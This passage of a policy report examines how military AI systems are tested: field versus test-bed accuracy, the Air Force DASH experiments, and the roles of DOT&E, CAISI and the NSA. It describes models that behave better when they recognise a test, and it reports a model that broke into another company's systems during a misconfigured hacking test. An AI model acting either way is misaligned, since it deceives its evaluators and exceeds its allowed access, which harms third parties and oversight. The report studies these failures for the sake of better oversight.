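30,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 300

independent trials. An evaluator who counted frames would claim a bound about a hundred times too low.

### Do better scores at home mean better scores elsewhere?

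Test-bed scores can predict field performance in two senses. A model's score may stay about the same in the field, or every model's score may fall while their ranking stays the same. A reliable ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between products, but a commander deciding whether to rely on one needs the score itself to be accurate.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that models keep their ranking on unfamiliar data. It compared many models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, and found a strong correlation for ordinary photographs, wildlife pictures and the FMoW satellite images. The correlation held across different model designs, amounts of training data and training times, but it was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for the tumor slides from different hospitals.

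A later paper, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), showed that noisy data, together with features unrelated to the right answer, can be enough to make the correlation negative. A network that fits mislabeled examples has to use these irrelevant features, so it becomes less accurate when they change. Military images with hasty or outdated labels could plausibly cause the same problem.

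Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that an average can also hide a reversal, where the model that is better overall is worse on some group of images. For example, two hypothetical classifiers might be tested on 1,000 unfamiliar images, 100 of which show camouflaged launchers. If classifier A gets 90% of the ordinary images and 30% of the camouflaged ones right, and classifier B gets 80% and 60%, A is more accurate overall, by 84% to 78%, but identifies half as many of the camouflaged launchers, which matter most. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote a program that searches for groups of images where such reversals occur. In one case, according to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients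 with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. A search through enough images can turn up some reversals by chance, so a reversal is more convincing when the images have something recognizable in common.

Studies from 2026 are mostly discouraging. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which covers a task close to intelligence work, describes predicting performance on a new dataset as impossible. It cites earlier research in which even predicting how methods would rank on new data was far from solved. *RealSWE* (2026) tested seven coding models on the kind of brief, incomplete requests that real users write. All seven solved fewer tasks than with the original, fuller descriptions. They lost similar fractions of their scores, but their ranking changed, and the gap between the strongest and weakest shrank from 19.8 to 15.8 percentage points.

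Unfamiliar inputs can be harder to detect when a model is more accurate. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares how well standard methods detect unfamiliar inputs across 56 image classifiers. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, then tended to get worse, because some training methods that raise accuracy also make the network represent familiar and unfamiliar images more similarly. An agency that bought the most accurate classifier and relied on it to flag unfamiliar images might have done better with a slightly less accurate one.

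A large difference between two models on familiar data usually seems to survive a moderate shift in the data, but a small difference may not. A buyer can't infer much from either about performance on a particular kind of target.

### Leaked answers and models that recognize a test

The effect of contamination on a score is easy to calculate in a simple case. If a share c of the test questions leaked into training, the model gets all of those right, and its true accuracy on the rest is a, then

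score = c + (1 − c)a

A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 68% if a fifth of the test had leaked into its training data and it answered all the leaked questions correctly. This would be harmless if every model gained equally, but the share of the test that a model has already seen depends on what data its developer collected.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks for AI agents, shows how much a score can rise when developers can see what they will be graded on. The agents could see some cases while they worked, but the evaluators scored their work on hidden ones. Scoring on the visible cases would have put three of the strongest models at 64 instead of 48 and lifted another model from eighth place to fifth. This isn't contamination in the strict sense, because the visible cases were not in the models' training data.

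The damage from this depended on what the hidden cases tested. On some design tasks the visible scores were 13 to 19 points too high, but choosing the attempt with the best visible score still gave 66 to 83% of the improvement possible from a perfect choice. On tasks where the hidden cases tested something new, the visible scores were 67 to 70 points too high. On one of these tasks, every attempt had a perfect visible score, so the scores gave no basis for choosing between them. NIST's AITE program withholds its test data for this reason, but if the withheld data resemble the public data too closely, scores would still overstate performance on new kinds of cases.

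Some language models can also recognize when they are being tested, and may behave better then. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of the test tasks. Testers will see violations in 1% of trials, and running more trials will make them more confident in the wrong figure. They can make tests harder to recognize by using records of real work or by mixing test tasks into real work. A simple missile classifier can't recognize a test, so the problem mainly concerns the general-purpose models that the military is now adopting.

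### Is it still the same system?

A system can change after a test in ways other than an update. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) advises teams to keep the model file, the precision of its stored numbers, the amount of text it can take in and the software that runs it fixed, and to repeat the benchmark whenever any of these changes. By this advice, a military unit that compresses a model to fit on a small computer should repeat the benchmark. The tests also need repeated attempts at each task, because a language model can succeed once and fail the next time on the same input.

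The setting changes too, partly in response to the system. Users learn what a model does well and give it different work, and enemies learn what it misses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes robustness in general-purpose models as more like monitoring a changing system than certifying a fixed one. Drift monitoring can show when an old test score is no longer valid, but it can't make that score valid again.

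### The DASH experiments

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a good case for these conditions because it has run several times and produced striking scores. In each round, software companies and a military team spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons. The crews then work through simulated combat problems. In May 2026, a larger event called MASH joined the tools from the earlier rounds into one sequence.

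| Round | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what actions are possible against a target or other object | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | Accuracy on par with humans |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate full courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, humans 48% |
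| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six assignments in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Joint air and space problems with changing rules of engagement | No figure | No figure |

The comparison in the first round had a sensible design. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, crews first worked without the tools, then used them on similar but not identical scenarios. The crews therefore had some practice before they used the tools, which is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed but could explain a small gain in accuracy.

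In DASH 2, the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes. That is roughly 400 times as many plans per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who helps lead the program, said that not all of the machines' plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Mistakes like this are hard to catch because the plan looks normal unless someone checks the forecast against the weapon's sensor.

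The speed of AI tools makes their output harder to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). At a minute each, one person would need 100 hours to check 6,000 solutions. Those solutions also amount to far fewer than 6,000 independent trials, since there are about 300 for each problem and solutions to the same problem probably share mistakes. The same account says that one adjustment would have raised the share of valid solutions from one tool from 70% to over 90%. That suggests a single fault caused most of the tool's errors, but the adjustment would have to be tested on new problems to show whether it worked.

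The best-known result comes from DASH 3, where 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the humans'. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports several caveats from Col. John Ohlund, who directs the program. The organizers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training. They also replaced classified performance data with unclassified approximations the crews didn't know. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and reworked the written briefing so that its software could process them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

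Weather caused the mistake the general described in DASH 2, but it played only a small part in the next round. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. Ohlund said there that weather wasn't a primary focus, but Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the experiments, described it to SIGNAL Media as a key focus in *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. Either way, the 97% is weak evidence that a tool would notice cloud between a sensor and its target.

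The Air Force's published accounts don't explain how plans were judged viable. The closest thing to an explanation is a solicitation on BidNet Direct for a round on courses of action, apparently DASH 3. It lists the measures for assessing the software as the team's speed, correctness and completeness, the number of chances to decide that the team missed, and user experience. It doesn't define a correct plan, or specify who would judge the plans or whether the judges would know which ones came from a machine.

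The 97% is the score of the best of seven teams' tools, and the accounts also omit the number of plans behind it. If all seven tools had a true rate of 90% and each produced 30 plans, the best score would average about 97% by luck alone. The lead over the humans' 48% is too large to be luck of this kind, but the best tool might well score lower in a second test.

Even if the 97% figure is accurate, it covers only generating courses of action, which Breaking Defense reports is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If each step were right 97% of the time and the errors were independent, all 13 would be right in only 67% of cases. MASH joined three steps, so it could have tested how errors build up. But DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund only on early trends in speed, and the analysis was still under way.

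The tools also kept changing. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes developers who sat behind the crews and rapidly made the changes they asked for. The number and quality of plans then rose in the second week. This is a good way to build software, but the results are a poor measure of it because the developers were adjusting their tools to the people who judged them. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the July 2026 round gave crews and companies live measurements of how each trial went, and that the organizers want to move successful tools to classified networks. A fresh test there, with real performance data and scenarios the developers haven't seen, would be more useful than another set of unclassified results.

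### What would settle the matter

Published pairs of results would show how well test beds predict field performance. Each pair would give the test-bed score for one version of a system and the same version's score in service, measured on a random sample of cases with carefully checked answers. Testers should write down their prediction of the field score before the system enters service. They should also break both scores down by condition, so that readers can tell whether a difference comes from a change in weather or a fault in the test. An agency that couldn't publish the scores could still publish the differences between them.

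A handful of paired test and field scores wouldn't be enough. If 20 systems showed a correlation of 0.8 between the two, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92, so test scores could be anything from a rough guide to field performance to a good one. Researchers should also allow for good models tending to do well everywhere. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does this by subtracting the part of each score that performance on familiar data predicts, then checking whether the remainders on two unfamiliar test sets correlate. If the remainders from test beds and the field correlated, a test bed's unfamiliar data would be adding information that a developer's own figures lack.

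Agencies field only the systems that pass, so the paired test-bed and field results would include no low scorers, and the correlation between them would probably look weaker than it is. To correct this, an agency could run a few rejected systems on the same field data without showing their answers to decision-makers.

Pairs should record decisions as well as accuracy. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) proposes a strict standard under which a benchmark is sufficient for a decision only if any two systems with the same results call for the same action. A benchmark that reports only accuracy fails this standard if two classifiers both score 90% but one makes all its mistakes on schools. The paper recommends deciding only where the evidence settles which action to take, and otherwise making the measurement that would settle it. In replays of existing data, this cut wrong decisions from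 1.19% to 0.027% on a dataset about toxic chemicals, and from 20.3% to 0.128% on one about materials. Those fields have measurements that can check each decision. A military would have to collect such measurements itself, in places where it may not be able to send anyone.

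## Who should run the tests

Whoever compares a system's test scores with its record in the field needs access to military data and enough independence to report a bad result. Four kinds of organization could do this work, though none is best in every respect: the military service that buys the system, an independent office inside the Defense Department, a civilian standards body, and the vendor or a contractor it hires.

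| Tester | Independence | Classified data | Expertise | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military service | Low, since it wants its program to succeed | Holds its own operational data | Knows the mission | Fast for small trials, slow for flight tests |
| Independent Pentagon office | High, if it has enough staff | Broad access, but short of secure workspace | Knows weapons testing, but lost specialists in 2025 | Slower, because it covers many programs |
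| Civilian standards body | High toward the military and vendors, low toward the White House | Mostly through partner agencies | Strong on measurement, but small | Depends on staff and computing power |
| Vendor or its contractor | Lowest | Usually little | Knows the model best | Fastest |

### Buyers and vendors

A military service has the crews and equipment for a realistic test, but it also has a stake in the result. That doesn't always stop it from admitting failure. An Air Force general, for example, disclosed the poor results of the service's target-recognition program. But that program was an experiment, and an officer whose budget depends on a system has more reason to choose easy tests.

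Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983 after scandals over how the services had tested their weapons. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), members of Congress recall the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed in tests.

A vendor can test a model the day it is finished, but the vendor also wants to sell it. Hiring an outside tester helps only a little if the vendor can choose a more lenient one next time. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House and now advises Anthropic, want Congress to mandate third-party audits of developers' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Such a law would make audits more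 independent if the government chose the auditor.

Contractors can also make dangerous mistakes. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a hacking test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in which the testing company Irregular misconfigured the setup and gave the model internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorized changes. Government testers could make the same error, so they too need to check that a test environment is isolated before putting a capable model in it.

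### The Pentagon's independent test office

DOT&E's director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, which makes it easier for the director to criticize a service's favorite program. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop work that was redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) found that the resulting cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests.

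Hegseth cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, or by 76%. Military Times (2026) reports that the number had recovered to 45 by September 2025. Over roughly the same period, the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173. The average load still rose:

before the cuts: 265 / 126 = 2.1 programs per post

after the partial recovery: 173 / 45 = 3.8 programs per post

These ratios are rough because some posts are administrative and the office also has military staff. They also leave out the loss of contractors. Hegseth ended the office's support from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the office's test data. Staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. They also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

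Staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, programs outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reports that the office had too few specialists in electronic warfare and closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies. However, the office built up new units for cyber and space. GAO's findings concern weapons of all kinds, but an office with too few specialists would probably find AI especially hard to judge because so many of the testing methods are new.

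The biggest gap is in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for prototyping and fielding weapons. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The law doesn't explicitly put these programs under the office, and its staff worry that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. In a letter to Congress, GAO raised the question of whether the law should explicitly require this oversight.

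The Pentagon defended the cuts as a way to save money and buy weapons faster. In his memorandum, Hegseth projected savings of more than $300 million a year and promised to "improve the lethality, readiness, and efficiency of our Armed Forces". In November 2025, according to Military Times, he argued for faster buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would accept a greater chance of buying a flawed weapon to lower the chance that troops go without one they need.

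Some of the 92 programs that left the oversight list did so for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests, cancellations and mergers. GAO found a greater risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. That is only mildly reassuring, since the office now has fewer people to detect such faults. The claim of redundancy is even weaker. The members of Congress write in their letter that the Pentagon has provided no analysis to justify the cuts and that the services are also reducing their own testing capabilities.

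### The Super Intelligence Office

On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programs, solicitations and partnerships continue as before. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term doesn't change existing rules. The office therefore presumably keeps its legal duties, including leading the assessment team that Section 1533 requires.

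The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has a conflict of interest. Its job is to get AI to troops "at speed and scale", and it is responsible for Maven, so its assessment team would be judging systems that the same office is trying to field. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under the department's research and engineering chief, which CDAO (2025) said would accelerate the adoption of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, supporters hoped the move would link laboratory research to battlefield use, while critics thought the loss of a direct line to the department's leaders would signal that AI wasn't a priority. The move also has a drawback for testing, because it put the office that assesses AI under the same official as much of the department's research.

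Outsiders also know less about who is responsible. Vincent found that the office's website now lists only two leaders, Cameron Stanley and principal deputy Andy Mapes, and that Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who directs Maven. If a test reveals a serious fault in Maven, Congress and the units that use the system need to know who has to fix the fault.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

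The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the main civilian tester of frontier models. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

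Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, sometimes with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal. Testers can compare versions with and without full safeguards to separate what the model can do from how well its safeguards hold. CAISI can also test the model again after release.

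Specialists from other agencies can join these tests through a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department's laboratories employ nuclear weapons designers, whom a standards body has little reason to hire. TRAINS lets CAISI use such knowledge without having to hold the laboratories' secrets.

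The arrangement is limited because developers take part voluntarily and CAISI is small. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told ABC 17 News that CAISI lacks the big companies' technical staff and computing power. Its security tests also mostly measure what a model could help an attacker do, so they would not show whether a missile classifier fails when it gets images from a new sensor.

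CAISI answers to the White House, though not to the vendors or the military. In June 2026, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI publish again where possible. He supported a role for the National Security Agency but argued that open findings help other researchers. He said CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, help businesses avoid unsafe products.

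### The National Security Agency and the June 2026 framework

In the spring of 2026, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that officials had also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests for AI used by federal, state and local governments.

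Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks, the decisive role. His order of June 2, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.
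2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The order rules out mandatory licensing. NIST's director has only a consulting role, and the benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model could go through the whole process without anyone testing how reliably it does a military job.

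The NSA knows how foreign hackers work and can compare a model's attacks with secret ones, advantages that no civilian body can match. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* quotes its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying "We want access to all the models". It also cites a New York Times report that the agency is trying out Anthropic's Mythos, partly to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. The NSA therefore has its own use for models that hack well, while its director decides which of them deserve extra scrutiny. The agency could be tempted to delay a rival's access to a useful model, or to be lenient with a company whose model it needs.

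The administration finalized the framework in August but has kept most of it private. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results. Officials told a handful of companies that they wouldn't publish the text. Other developers might stay out because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), with no sign of its release since. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit the group filed on September 1 for the text, the names of participating companies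 and the legal basis.

One of the framework's known rules excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This leaves a large gap in testing. A developer can't recall an open model after releasing it, so testing it beforehand would be especially valuable.

Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote on X that a developer can decline the program but not the label, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The government also has other ways to apply pressure. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities,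 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The story names no sources for this. It also reports that the administration asked companies to pause research that could help break encryption. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since denied slowing AI. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency didn't say whether it had asked for a pause. Because the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a delayed model failed a test.

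### Arrangements abroad

In Britain, a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models. It was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's founding paper says the institute is separate from any regulator and will not certify models as "safe". Developers voluntarily give it early access to their models, as they do with CAISI.

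The British institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in October 2024. Their joint report described the methods and results of tests covering biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. The British institute also gives away Inspect, the software it built to run evaluations, so outsiders can repeat tests that don't depend on secret data. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government will get early access to models under the new American framework.

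India focused on common criteria for its armed forces. In October 2024, its Defence Ministry launched the Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework, which has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Unlike the American benchmark of hacking ability, these criteria cover brittleness directly. But criteria alone don't ensure that the tester is independent of the forces that want the system.

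NATO spreads testing across many sites. Its accelerator for defense start-ups, DIANA, announced in March 2024 that its network would grow to 182 test centers in 28 countries. The centers cover many technologies besides AI. A small company can use one without building its own, and a network can offer more climates and equipment than a single site. But buyers couldn't rank products tested at different centers unless the centers shared test sets and scoring rules.

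### How much secrecy do tests need?

Secrecy protects test results as well as test questions. A report that a classifier fails on camouflaged launchers would show an enemy how to evade it. A hacking benchmark may also contain attacks that still work, and companies want to protect unreleased models. But the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating such material in government systems gives spies and hackers an attractive target.

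But secrecy also hides mistakes in the test. Suppose a model counts as "covered" if it solves 90% of a benchmark's tasks, but 12% of the tasks are broken, so even a correct solution fails. A model that could solve every task would score 88% and not count as covered. Developers would probably notice the fault if they saw the tasks, but only the NSA and its partners can see those in a classified benchmark. By contrast, NIST's AITE program publishes its scoring rules, so outsiders can work out how poorly its example model did.

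A columnist at Semafor points out that governments don't approve drugs or test cars using secret methods, but suspects officials have little to hide yet because the science of testing AI is so new. If so, outside criticism would be especially useful now. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also calls for decisions about AI to rest on "verifiable evidence" instead of faith in institutions.

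An agency could publish what it measures, how it calculates scores, who takes part and how a developer can appeal, while keeping the tasks and any dangerous results classified. Whether to publish the exact threshold is harder to decide, because a developer who knew it might tune a model to score just below it. There seems to be no similar reason to withhold the whole framework.

The Pentagon has also become more secretive about ordinary weapons tests. According to the letter from members of Congress, the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by July 31, 2026. The members asked it to put them back. The law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of each annual report.

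Where results must stay secret, a second team with clearances and no stake in the program can recheck a random sample. If 5% of the reports contain a serious error that a recheck would reveal, the chance of finding at least one among k reports is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

or about 64% for 20 reports and 95% for 60. The rechecking team would need the raw data and the authority to report to Congress. DOT&E has that authority, but it would need more specialists and secure workspace to do this for AI.
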